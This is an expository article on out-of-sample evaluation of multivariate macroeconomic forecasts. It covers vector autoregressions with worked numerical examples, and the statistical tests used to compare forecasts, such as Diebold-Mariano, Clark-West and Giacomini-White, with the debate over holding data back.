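# Out-of-sample evaluation of multivariate macroeconomic forecasts

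## How a multivariate forecast is made and scored

Out-of-sample evaluation means judging a forecasting model by its predictions for periods that were not used to fit it. Economists apply it mostly to models of a few linked series, such as output growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, because people who need a forecast of one usually need the others too. The standard model is the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from past values of all of them. Christopher Sims proposed it as a general framework for macroeconomics in 1980. Stock and Watson (2001) recall in *Vector Autoregressions* that none of the older approaches looked especially trustworthy at the time. Small VARs have since become a benchmark for newer forecasting systems.

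To test a multivariate forecasting model, an economist fits it to data up to some quarter, uses it to predict the following quarters, and measures how far the predictions are from the published figures.

### A two-variable model worked by hand

Take output growth, g, and inflation, π, both in per cent at an annual rate and both quarterly. A VAR with one lag has one equation for each variable, and each equation contains a constant and last quarter's value of both variables. Suppose that least squares, the method that makes the sum of squared misses within the sample as small as possible, has produced these coefficients from sixty quarters of data:

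gₜ = 1.9 + 0.5 gₜ₋₁ − 0.2 πₜ₋₁ + uₜ

πₜ = 0.1 + 0.1 gₜ₋₁ + 0.8 πₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The last terms, u and v, are each quarter's surprises, which average zero and may be correlated with each other. The coefficients are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but their signs are plausible, with high inflation lowering growth a quarter later and strong growth slightly raising inflation.

Let quarter 60 be the forecast origin, the date at which the forecast is made and after which no data may enter it. Growth in that quarter was 1 per cent and inflation 6. As OTexts' *Vector autoregressions* sets out the procedure, the forecaster sets the future surprises to zero and puts the latest values into the equations:

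growth in quarter 61: 1.9 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2

inflation in quarter 61: 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0

For quarter 62 there are no data to put in, so the forecasts for quarter 61 take their place:

growth in quarter 62: 1.9 + 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.5

inflation in quarter 62: 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 4.22

The horizon, h, is the number of periods between the origin and the period predicted. It is 1 for the first pair of forecasts and 2 for the second, and repeating the same step gives forecasts at any longer horizon.

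### The return to the estimated mean

If inflation had risen through 3, 4 and 5 per cent to 6, the model would forecast 5.0 and then 4.22 per cent, whereas a straight-line extrapolation would give 7 and then 8. The difference is purely a result of the model's arithmetic.

There is one pair of values that the two equations reproduce: growth of 3 and inflation of 2. (Put them in and they come out again: 1.9 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 3, and 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.6 = 2.) This pair is the model's estimated mean. In quarter 60 growth stood 2 points below it and inflation 4 points above. Once the variables are expressed as gaps from the mean, the constants drop out and each iteration simply applies the same four coefficients to the gaps again. With these coefficients and this starting point, the gaps after h quarters are

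growth: −6 × 0.7ʰ + 4 × 0.6ʰ

inflation: 6 × 0.7ʰ − 2 × 0.6ʰ

The 0.7 and the 0.6 are the eigenvalues of the two-by-two table of coefficients, which determine how quickly repeated multiplication by the table shrinks or stretches a vector. When every eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, the VAR is stationary, meaning that its variables fluctuate around a fixed mean, and its forecasts converge to that mean as the horizon grows.

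| Horizon (quarters) | Growth forecast | Inflation forecast | Share of inflation gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (data) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 5.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 4.22 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.08 | 3.18 | 30% |
| 8 | 2.72 | 2.31 | 8% |
| 12 | 2.93 | 2.08 | 2% |

At long horizons, the largest eigenvalue determines how quickly a forecast returns to the mean, and modest changes in it matter a great deal. Clark and McCracken (2013), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, write out the h-quarter forecast for a single variable, using an equation with constant a and coefficient b on the last value. The last observation has a weight of bʰ, and the rest of the forecast comes from the constant. If b is 0.7, the gap between inflation and its mean halves within three quarters, and about 6 per cent of it remains after two years. If b is 0.95, 66 per cent remains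 after two years, and the gap takes more than three years to halve. If b is exactly 1, the series has no mean to return to.

Persistent series pose a second difficulty, because their estimated mean, a/(1 − b), is sensitive to small changes in b. If the constant a is 0.1 and b is 0.95, the mean is 2 per cent. Raising b to 0.97, a difference that sixty quarters of data could hardly detect, raises the mean to 3.3 per cent.

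A forecast can move away from the mean before returning to it. If growth had been exactly at its mean of 3 in quarter 60, with inflation still at 6, the growth forecast would have dropped to about 2 over two quarters before recovering. A VAR with several lags can also carry a recent rise forward for a while before turning. The mean is that of the series used to fit the model. For data that wander without a fixed mean, the usual advice is to fit the VAR to changes. Forecasts of the changes then return to the average change, and the forecast level keeps rising or falling along a line.

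When the latest data are far from their average, a stationary VAR's forecasts normally disagree with the recent trend, because the model assumes that the average of the estimation data still holds. The disagreement is not a sign that the model has detected a turning point. If the average has since shifted, forecasts from every origin will converge to the wrong level until the new data have moved the estimates.

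### Errors, scores and benchmarks

The published value against which a forecaster scores a forecast is the outturn. Statistical agencies revise many such figures later, so the choice of which published value to use is a real one. The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which leaves squared errors alone but flips the sign of any average error.)

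Let the outturns for quarters 61 to 63 be 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 for growth and 5.5, 5.0 and 4.0 for inflation. Keep the coefficients as they are, move the origin forward one quarter at a time, and forecast afresh from the newest data:

| Origin | Quarter forecast | h | Growth: forecast | Growth: error | Inflation: forecast | Inflation: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61 | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 5.00 | +0.50 |
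| 61 | 62 | 1 | 1.30 | +0.70 | 4.60 | +0.40 |
| 62 | 63 | 1 | 1.90 | +0.60 | 4.30 | −0.30 |
| 60 | 62 | 2 | 1.50 | +0.50 | 4.22 | +0.78 |
| 61 | 63 | 2 | 1.63 | +0.87 | 3.91 | +0.09 |

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the average of the squared errors at one horizon. For inflation one quarter ahead, it is (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09)/3, or 0.17. Its square root, the RMSE, converts this back to percentage points and is 0.41. Two quarters ahead, the inflation RMSE rises to 0.56. For growth, the RMSE is 0.54 one quarter ahead and 0.71 two quarters ahead. Squaring makes an error of 2 points count four times as much as an error of 1, so one quarter with a very large error can account for most of the MSFE over a decade.

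Each variable has its own MSFE at each horizon. The sum of the growth and inflation scores would depend on the units and on how volatile each series is. Clark and McCracken note in the same work that most research on point forecasts scores the variables one by one, even when a single model produced all the forecasts.

An RMSE of 0.41 can be judged good or bad only against a benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the no-change forecast, also called the random walk, which repeats the latest value at every horizon. Its one-quarter errors for inflation in the example are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.0, which give an MSFE of 0.50, three times that of the VAR. But the invented outturns fall towards 2 per cent, which favours any model that returns to a mean of 2. If inflation had instead risen to 7, 8 and 9 per cent, the no-change forecast would have had a much lower MSFE than the VAR.

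A more demanding benchmark is the autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own past alone, so comparing a multivariate model with it shows how much the other variables contribute. *Tests of forecast accuracy and forecast encompassing*, a worked example from the maker of the statistical software Stata, compares a two-lag autoregression for the change in US inflation with a two-lag VAR that adds the change in unemployment. Starting from an initial sample of 218 quarters, it generates 55 one-quarter forecasts, with an MSFE of 0.921 for the autoregression and 0.904 for the VAR. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether a difference this small is due to more than chance.

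The survey forecast is the average or median of professional forecasters' predictions at the time. These forecasters can use judgement and news from the current quarter, so comparing them with a model whose data stop a quarter earlier measures differences in information as well as skill.

### Iterated and direct forecasts, points and densities

The two-quarter forecast above was iterated, meaning that it applied a one-quarter model twice. Combining the two steps gives a single formula for the inflation forecast, 0.37 + 0.13 g + 0.62 π, where g and π are growth and inflation at the origin. A direct forecast estimates those three numbers without using the one-quarter model, by regressing inflation on growth and inflation from two quarters earlier. Each horizon needs its own regression, so a direct forecast eight quarters ahead uses growth and inflation from eight quarters earlier.

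If the one-quarter model is right, the two methods agree in a large enough sample. They differ in a small one, and *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) describes the choice as a tradeoff between bias and estimation noise. Iteration uses the data more efficiently, but any error in the one-quarter equations compounds with the horizon. The direct regression is more robust to a badly specified one-quarter model, but its coefficients are noisier and it has fewer observations. At origin 60, the one-lag VAR can use 59 pairs of adjacent quarters, while a direct regression eight quarters ahead can use 52 pairs of quarters eight apart.

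All the forecasts so far are point forecasts, single numbers. A density forecast gives a probability for every range of values, and central banks often publish one as a fan chart. If the quarterly surprises are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for inflation and 1 for growth, the density for inflation in quarter 61 is a bell curve centred on 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Quarter 61's surprises feed into quarter 62, so the variance for quarter 62 is 0.5² + (0.8 × 0.5)² + (0.1 × 1)², or 0.42, and the standard deviation is 0.65. In practice forecasters mostly simulate the density by drawing random surprises, running the model forward, and repeating this many times. Uncertainty about the coefficients widens the curve further.

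A common score for a density is the logarithm of the curve's height at the outturn, and higher scores are better. For quarter 61, where the outturn is 5.5, the curve with standard deviation 0.5 scores −0.73. A curve with the same centre but half the width scores −1.53, and one twice as wide scores −1.04. All three have a point forecast of 5.0 and so the same squared error, which means they would rank equally by MSFE.

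### Why a good fit to past data is weak evidence

Least squares guarantees that the example's coefficients fit quarters 1 to 60 better than any other set of one-lag coefficients could. It would do so even if growth and inflation were unrelated, so this fit is not evidence that the model is good.

Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, uses an estimated mean to show that such a guaranteed gain in fit within the sample is matched by an equal expected loss outside it. Suppose the true mean is 2 and the sample is 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the estimate is 2.5. The squared errors sum to 5 around the estimate and 6 around the true mean, so the estimate fits the sample better by 1. For four new observations from the same source, the sum of squared errors will on average be larger around 2.5 than around 2 by 4 × 0.5², which is also 1. Hansen proves a general version for large samples.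 For a correctly specified model with k coefficients, fitting raises twice the log-likelihood by k on average within the sample and lowers it by k on average in a new sample of equal length.

In a VAR, k grows quickly. With K variables and p lags there are K + pK² coefficients: six in the example, 80 for five variables and three lags, and 333 for the nine-variable, four-lag system that Stock and Watson mention. With sixty quarters of data, each equation in the nine-variable system would have 37 coefficients to estimate from 56 usable observations, so it would fit the past closely. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) trace the main advantage of out-of-sample comparison to overfitting, because complex models fit a given dataset better than simple ones but tend to fit worse outside it.

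The usual remedy for larger systems is the Bayesian VAR, which pulls the coefficients towards simple prior values. Each estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the least-squares estimate, with more weight on the least-squares estimate as the sample lengthens. Many forecasters centre the prior on a random walk, with a coefficient of one on each variable's own last value. The more strongly they pull the coefficients towards this prior, the more slowly the forecasts return to the mean.

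A good fit can result from the search for predictors as well as from estimation noise. A researcher may try ten candidate predictors and report the one that fits best, or use one that the profession as a whole selected in a similar way. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, list both among the reasons for testing out of sample, along with the instability of many economic relationships over time. Holding data back helps with all of these problems, but only as long as nobody uses the held-back quarters to choose the model. Researchers who keep revising a model after testing it on the same forty quarters end up fitting it to those quarters too.

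### Estimation windows on a timeline of 100 quarters

Suppose the data run to quarter 100. The economist fits the model to the first R = 60 quarters to make the first forecast, and compares the forecasts with the outcomes in the remaining P = 40. As the forecast origin moves forward from quarter 60, the economist has to decide whether to refit the model and, if so, on which data.

- The fixed window estimates the coefficients once, on quarters 1 to 60. Later forecasts start from newer data but use the old coefficients, as in the worked example.
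- The rolling window re-estimates at each origin on the latest 60 quarters, dropping the oldest whenever it adds a new one.
- The expanding window, also called recursive, re-estimates at each origin on everything since quarter 1.

Each character in the diagram stands for two quarters. An equals sign marks data used in the estimation. The final pair "-x" spans a horizon of h = 4 quarters, and x marks the quarter being forecast.

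```
                      1                             61               100
sample split          RRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRPPPPPPPPPPPPPPPPPPPP
origin 60, all three  ==============================-x..................
origin 80, fixed      ==============================..........-x........
origin 80, rolling    ..........==============================-x........
origin 80, expanding  ========================================-x........
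origin 96, fixed      ==============================..................-x
origin 96, rolling    ..................==============================-x
origin 96, expanding  ================================================-x
```

Which window forecasts better is an empirical question. The split between R and P is also a trade-off, because a larger P provides more forecasts for measuring accuracy but leaves a smaller R, which makes the estimates behind each forecast worse. Clark and McCracken remarked in their survey that the literature offered little guidance on the best split.

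Researchers nearly always run exercises of this kind after the forecast period has ended. Stock and Watson re-estimated their VAR for each quarter from 1985 to 2000 using the data available when they wrote, including revisions made after each forecast date, so theirs is a pseudo out-of-sample exercise. A real-time exercise would use only the figures published by each forecast date.

The last usable origin is quarter 100 − h, because a later forecast would have no outturn. That leaves P − h + 1 forecasts at horizon h:

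| Horizon h | Last origin | Forecasts to score | Forecasts with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 98 | 39 | 20 |
| 4 | 96 | 37 | 10 |
| 8 | 92 | 33 | 5 |
| 12 | 88 | 29 | 3 |

With 262 quarters of actual data and R = 132, the same count gives 127 four-quarter forecasts, with origins from the end of 1979 to the middle of 2011. The third column shrinks slowly, but the fourth shrinks faster because the forecasts overlap. A forecast from quarter 60 to quarter 68 and one from quarter 61 to quarter 69 share seven of their eight quarters, and a surprise in any of those seven affects both forecast errors. Ten years of outturns therefore cover 33 two-year forecasts but only five separate two-year periods.

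## What statistical theory says a forecast comparison can show

In Stata's worked example, the VAR's MSFE was less than 2 per cent below the autoregression's, and a few unusual quarters could reverse a gap that small. A test of forecast accuracy compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce, but the economist must first decide what "equally accurate" means. Two models may be equally accurate with their true coefficients but unequal with coefficients estimated from sixty quarters of data.

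### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

The most widely used test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. For each outturn, subtract the loss of one forecast from the loss of the other. With squared errors, this loss differential is

dₜ = e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ²

where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecast errors. Its average over the P forecasts, d̄, is the difference between the two MSFEs. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that d has an expected value of zero. The statistic divides the average by its standard error:

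DM = d̄ / √(S/P)

If the loss differentials are independent, S is their variance and DM is the ordinary t-statistic for a mean. In the two-variable example, the no-change forecast of inflation had squared errors of 0.25, 0.25 and 1.00 one quarter ahead, and the VAR had 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. The loss differentials are therefore 0, 0.09 and 0.91. Their mean is 0.33 and its standard error is 0.29, so DM is 1.15. In a large sample with equally accurate forecasts, DM is approximately standard normal and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, but three quarterly observations are far too few for that approximation.

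When forecasts overlap, their loss differentials are correlated, and the variance of the average includes covariances:

S = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … )

Here γ₀ is the variance of d, and γⱼ is the covariance between loss differentials j quarters apart. Well-specified h-quarter forecasts share surprises only when their origins are less than h quarters apart, so the sum usually stops at h − 1. If the loss differentials of four-quarter forecasts have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters, S is four times γ₀. This doubles the standard error and makes forty forecasts about as informative as ten independent ones. Estimates of these covariances are noisy, and *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the estimated S can be negative.

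The test assumes that d has a constant mean and variance, and that its covariances depend only on the distance between quarters and approach zero as that distance grows. It assumes very little about the forecasts, which may be biased and may come from a model, a survey or one person's judgement. But if one forecaster is better for twenty quarters and the other is better by the same margin for the next twenty, the average of d is zero even though the two were never equally accurate.

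### Equal accuracy at the true coefficients

When a model produces the forecasts, noise in its estimated coefficients affects every forecast error. In 1996 Kenneth West showed how to use these errors to infer accuracy at the true coefficients, the values the estimates would converge to with unlimited data. Clark and McCracken describe his result in their survey. The average loss is still approximately normal in large samples, but its variance has three components: the variance with known coefficients, a term for estimation noise, and a term for the covariance between the two. The weight on the estimation term depends on the type of window and the ratio of P to R. For R = 60 and P = 40, West's formulas give a weight of 0.47 with an expanding window, 0.52 with a rolling window and 0.67 with a fixed one.

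The correction disappears when an economist compares the MSFEs of two least-squares models, neither of which contains the other, so the economist can use the plain Diebold-Mariano statistic. This is because least squares picks the coefficients that minimise squared error, and near a minimum, small mistakes in the coefficients hardly change the expected loss. The correction is also negligible when P is small relative to R.

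Most VAR comparisons instead involve nested models, because the benchmark is usually an autoregression, and a VAR becomes an autoregression when the coefficients on the other variables are zero. If those coefficients are zero, both models make the same forecast at the true coefficients, so d is zero in every quarter and has no variance. Any observed difference between the forecasts then comes from estimation noise, and the numerator and denominator of the DM ratio both shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

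Michael McCracken derived the distribution of equal-MSFE tests for nested models. Clark and McCracken (2000), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, did the same for encompassing tests, which check whether a model's forecast could become more accurate when combined with the other model's. The distributions are not normal, and they depend on the number of extra coefficients, the ratio of P to R and the type of window. Researchers take critical values from tables or from a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial datasets in which the extra variables have no predictive power. This theory leaves out much of practical VAR forecasting. Clark and McCracken noted in 2013 that the distributions are difficult to derive for iterated forecasts beyond one quarter, and that no results existed for VARs with unit roots, where a series has no mean to return to.

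Models can also overlap, sharing some predictors but not others. The economist may then not know in advance whether d has any variance. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) deals with this by adding a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano ratio.

### The cost of useless terms and the Clark-West adjustment

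Suppose inflation fluctuates around a mean of 2 per cent with independent surprises of variance 1. A small model always forecasts 2, while a larger model has one coefficient, the mean, which it estimates as the average of the last R quarters. The small model's expected squared error is 1. The larger model's estimate has a variance of 1/R and is unrelated to next quarter's surprise, so its expected squared error is 1 + 1/R, or 1.017 with sixty quarters. The larger model is therefore less accurate on average, even though both models are correctly specified.

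Estimating k useless coefficients from R observations adds a penalty of roughly k/R times the variance of the surprises, and more when k is a sizeable fraction of R. Each equation in a VAR with five variables and three lags has twelve more coefficients than an autoregression. If all twelve are useless, the penalty is at least 20 per cent at R = 60. The VAR in Stata's example had only two extra terms and 218 quarters at the start. If those terms were useless, the penalty would have been about 0.9 per cent, but the VAR finished 1.8 per cent ahead.

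Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, estimate this penalty from the forecasts themselves. Let f₁ and e₁ be the small model's forecast and error, and f₂ and e₂ the larger model's. A line of algebra gives

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(f₁ − f₂) − (f₁ − f₂)²

If the extra terms are useless, nothing in the larger model can predict e₁, and the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is never positive, and it is what pushes the comparison in the small model's favour. Clark and West add it back, which gives an adjusted loss differential:

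c = e₁² − [e₂² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

In the following invented example the small model always forecasts 2.

| Quarter | Outturn | Larger model's forecast | e₁² | e₂² | (f₁ − f₂)² | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| Average | | | 1.125 | 1.205 | 0.330 | 0.25 |

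The small model has the lower MSFE, but the adjustment cuts the larger model's MSFE from 1.205 to 0.875, which is below the small model's. The t-statistic for the average of c is 0.39, too small to reject equal accuracy. Clark and West reject at the 10 per cent level when it exceeds 1.282 and at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.645. They reject only for large positive values because useful extra terms can only lower the MSFE at the true coefficients.

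These critical values come from the normal distribution, which the statistic follows only approximately. Clark and West checked them against 400 pairs of tabulated one-quarter distributions, half for rolling and half for expanding windows. In nearly every case, the 10 per cent test would have a size (the rate at which it rejects a true hypothesis) between 5 and 10 per cent. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

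A rejection is evidence that the extra variables contain predictive information, but it does not mean that the larger model forecasts better with the data available. If the four quarters in the table repeated nine times, the t-statistic would rise to 1.33 and the test would reject at the 10 per cent level, even though the small model would still have the lower MSFE.

### Equal accuracy with the coefficients as estimated

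An economist choosing a model for next quarter's forecast has to use estimated coefficients, which contain error. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, published in *Econometrica* in 2006, therefore include this error in their null hypothesis, under which two forecasts made with the estimated coefficients have equal expected loss. Their test compares whole forecasting methods, including the equations, the estimation procedure and the length of the estimation window.

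If the true mean in the example of the two inflation models is 2 + δ instead of 2, the small model's expected squared error is 1 + δ², and the larger model's is still 1 + 1/R. With a window of sixty quarters, the two are equal when δ is about 0.13. If the true mean is 2.1, the larger model is more accurate at the true coefficients, and a test of that hypothesis will favour it given enough data. But when the mean is estimated from sixty quarters, the small model's forecast of 2 has the lower expected squared error, 1.010 against 1.017, because estimating the mean adds more error than ignoring a gap of 0.1.

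With a rolling window of sixty quarters, each loss differential is the same function of the latest sixty-one observations. Estimation error does not shrink as the sample grows, so the differential keeps a positive variance even when the models are nested. The average of a long series of differentials is approximately normal, so the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic can be used with normal critical values. The theory also covers Bayesian VARs and allows the distribution of the data to drift over time, but it excludes unit roots.

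This argument fails with an expanding window because the two models cannot be equally accurate at every origin. If δ is 0.13, the two inflation models are equally accurate at quarter 60, but by quarter 100 the expected squared error is 1.010 for the larger model and still 1.017 for the smaller one. As the window grows, the estimation error shrinks toward zero, so the comparison is again between the models at their true coefficients, with a non-normal distribution when the models are nested. Clark and McCracken have built a test for expanding windows that covers some pairs of nested single-equation models, but in their 2013 paper they reported no theoretically justified test of this null for VARs. The argument also fails with a fixed window, because all the forecasts use a single set of estimates and a longer evaluation sample does not average out the estimation error in that set.

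The rolling-window result also assumes that R is small and fixed while P grows without limit. Macroeconomists often overlook this condition, and R = 60 with P = 40 is far from meeting it.

Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether anything known at the forecast origin could have predicted which forecast would do better. The economist picks some indicators, such as the last loss differential or a business cycle measure, and tests whether they are related to the next loss differential. If they are, the estimated relation can guide the choice of forecast. Taken literally, the null is very demanding. Giacomini and White show that with squared errors it holds only if the two forecasts are identical or the best possible forecast lies exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examined when it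 can hold at all. A failure to reject is better read as a lack of evidence that the chosen indicators are related to the next loss differential.

### Scoring several variables together

All of these tests score one variable at a time. The simplest joint score is a weighted MSFE, which multiplies each variable's squared error by a weight and adds up the results. A common weight is the inverse of the series' variance, which keeps a volatile variable from dominating the total. The Diebold-Mariano test works with any loss, so the weighted sum can replace the single squared error in d.

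The choice of weights is a judgement about which errors matter. The choice between levels and growth rates is also such a judgement, though less obviously. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, objected that MSFE rankings can differ between levels and changes, even though a linear model makes the same predictions whichever way it is written.

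Suppose two models forecast 100 times the logarithm of output over the next two quarters. Because the level at the forecast origin is known, the growth error in the first quarter equals the level error. In the second quarter, the growth error is the change in the level error from the first quarter.

| | Level errors | Sum of squares | Growth errors | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
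| Model B | 0.5, −0.9 | 1.06 | 0.5, −1.4 | 2.21 |

Model B is more accurate in levels and model A is more accurate in growth rates, even though the forecasts and outturns are the same. Model A got one quarter's growth wrong and the next quarter's exactly right, so its level stayed wrong. Model B made two growth errors in opposite directions, so its level was never far off. Someone who needs the level of output, perhaps to project tax revenue, has reason to prefer model B, while someone who needs each quarter's growth has reason to prefer model A. The ranking cannot reverse in this way for a single variable forecast one quarter ahead, because the level error and the growth error are then the same.

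Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that is the same whether forecasts are expressed in levels or growth. It is the determinant of the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the errors, stacked across every variable and horizon. If the forecasts are unbiased, this matrix is the covariance matrix of the errors. Going from levels to growth multiplies the stacked errors by a matrix whose determinant is 1, which leaves the measure unchanged.

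The determinant also reflects the correlation between forecast errors, which a weighted MSFE leaves out. Suppose models C and D each have an MSFE of 1 for growth and 1 for inflation. Model C's two errors are uncorrelated, while model D's have a correlation of 0.8. An equally weighted MSFE is 2 for both models, but the determinant is 1 for model C and 0.36 for model D. Model D scores better on the determinant because it forecasts the difference between growth and inflation more accurately, with an MSFE of 0.4 against 2 for model C. But it is less accurate for their sum, which is roughly the growth of nominal output, with an MSFE of 3.6 against 2. The determinant therefore avoids an arbitrary choice of weights but doesn't account for which combinations of variables the user needs.

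In *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* (1995), Armstrong and Fildes disputed the proposal, arguing that invariance is only one criterion among several and that the supporting simulation had no clear connection with real data. Other critics object that when the coefficients are known, the determinant ranks models by their one-step errors alone. In *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* (2016), Hendry and Martinez answer that this does not hold when forecasters must estimate the coefficients.

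A more practical obstacle is the amount of data required. When the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecast origins, the determinant is zero regardless of forecast quality. In the 100-quarter example, 33 origins have outturns at all of the first eight horizons. That is barely enough for four variables, which give 32 rows of errors, and too few for five, which give 40. Hendry and Martinez avoid this problem by using a different estimator of the matrix, which usually ranked the forecasts correctly in their simulations.

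For density forecasts, the natural joint score is the log predictive score, which applies the log score for one variable to the joint density of them all. If the forecast density for K variables is normal with covariance matrix Σ, and e is the vector of errors, the score is

−½ [K ln 2π + ln |Σ| + e′Σ⁻¹e]

The log score of a Gaussian density forecast is the sum of a constant, a term that depends on the determinant of the forecast covariance matrix, and a term that weights the squares and cross-products of the errors using the inverse of that matrix. Suppose two such forecasts of growth and inflation have the same centre and variances of 1, but one treats the errors as independent and the other gives them a correlation of 0.8. If both errors are +1, the correlated density scores −1.88 and the independent one −2.84. If the errors are +1 and −1, the correlated density scores −6.33 and the independent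 one still scores −2.84. Rewriting forecasts of the whole path in growth rates does not change the difference between two models' scores.

The difference in log scores can also serve as d in a Diebold-Mariano test, as Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini proposed in 2007. But Clark and McCracken found that even studies of density forecasts commonly score variables one by one, and they left further work on tests for whole vectors of variables for later.

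### Whether to hold data back at all

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, challenged the assumption that economists should split the sample when they want to know whether one variable helps to predict another. Useless variables improve the fit within the sample, but the critical values of an ordinary F-test already allow for that. Searching through many predictors and reporting only the best one invalidates the F-test, but it also invalidates an out-of-sample test if the search reuses the held-back quarters.

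Splitting the sample also reduces a test's power, the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis. As a rough illustration, suppose inflation has a mean of 2.25 and independent surprises of variance 1, and a researcher tests at the 5 per cent level whether the mean exceeds 2. The test detects that it does 80 per cent of the time with all 100 quarters, but only 47 per cent of the time with the last forty alone. The loss in a real out-of-sample test will differ, because that test also uses the first sixty quarters to estimate the coefficients. Inoue and Kilian find that in-sample tests have more power in many cases of practical interest, so a predictor's failure out of sample does not necessarily discredit its success in sample.

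Inoue and Kilian argue that out-of-sample tests waste information when the hypothesis concerns the true coefficients, and Giacomini and White concede this. Inoue and Kilian concede that choosing a forecasting model is a different problem, in which a misspecified model may be the better choice.

Francis Diebold took a similar view of the Diebold-Mariano test. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he wrote that he and Mariano had intended it for comparing forecasts, but that most of the later literature used it to compare models. He considers full-sample methods simpler and more compelling for comparing models. These include information criteria, which penalize a model for each estimated coefficient. He allows that pseudo out-of-sample procedures may be less vulnerable to data mining than some popular full-sample ones.

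Hansen and Timmermann, in a *Comment* printed with Diebold's article, calculated how much harder it is to find a spuriously successful model out of sample than in sample. They simulated a target that no predictor could forecast and counted how often a model with four useless predictors beat the true model by a set margin. A single such model reaches that margin 5 per cent of the time in sample. To have the same 5 per cent chance out of sample, a researcher had to try every set of four from a pool of twenty predictors, 4,845 models in all, and keep the best. Success is rarer out of sample because estimation noise makes the larger model's forecasts less accurate.

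The Clark-West adjustment removes that handicap, and Hansen and Timmermann accept that their argument is weaker for adjusted tests. The unadjusted test gives few false positives but often misses predictors that work. Todd Clark wrote on the user forum for Estima's *DMARIANO*, a software routine for the test, that because the unadjusted test is conservative for nested models at short horizons, a rejection in favour of the larger model is a good sign that the larger model is more accurate. Hansen and Timmermann also grant that out-of-sample tests have little power for hypotheses about coefficients, and that a researcher who searches for a favourable split between R and P can raise a 5 per cent rejection rate above 20 per cent.

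In *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, Clark (2000) simulated searches through as many as twenty useless predictors. Most of the out-of-sample tests rejected at about the right rate when the search used only the first R quarters. They were of little help when the search used the whole sample and the researcher split it afterwards, a practice Clark describes as common.

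Hansen and Timmermann also argue that relationships change. A full-sample test gives one result for the whole period, but a sequence of forecasts can show that a method worked in one decade and failed in the next. This is a stronger reason to hold data back than protection against mining, because a penalty for extra coefficients does not address a relationship that has broken down. A full-sample comparison is also impossible for survey forecasts and any others that come without an equation to refit. Diebold and Mariano designed their test for this situation, in which the economist has only the forecast errors.

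## Simulation evidence on short evaluation samples

The critical values in the last section come from large-sample theory, but macroeconomists often have only 40 to 100 quarters of outturns against which to score forecasts. To find out whether that is enough, econometricians simulate thousands of datasets in which two forecasts are equally accurate by construction, run a test on each, and count the rejections. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject in about 5 per cent of the datasets. With overlapping forecasts and few quarters, the original Diebold-Mariano test rejects far more often than that.

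### Why forty quarters hold about ten independent results

The last section treated forty four-quarter forecasts as equivalent to ten independent ones. This assumed that their loss differentials have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three quarters, which make the long-run variance S equal to 4γ₀. Forecast errors have these correlations when each quarter brings an independent surprise of the same variance. The error of a good forecast of growth over four quarters is then the sum of four surprises, and the errors of forecasts made one quarter apart share three of them.

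Whether the loss differential has the same correlations depends on how the two forecasts differ. If they always differ by the same amount c, then e₂ = e₁ + c and

d = e₁² − e₂² = −2ce₁ − c²

which rises and falls in proportion to e₁, so the correlations carry over unchanged. If one forecast's squared error dominates the differential and the surprises are normal, the correlations are the squares of these figures. S is then 2.75γ₀, and the forty forecasts are worth about fifteen.

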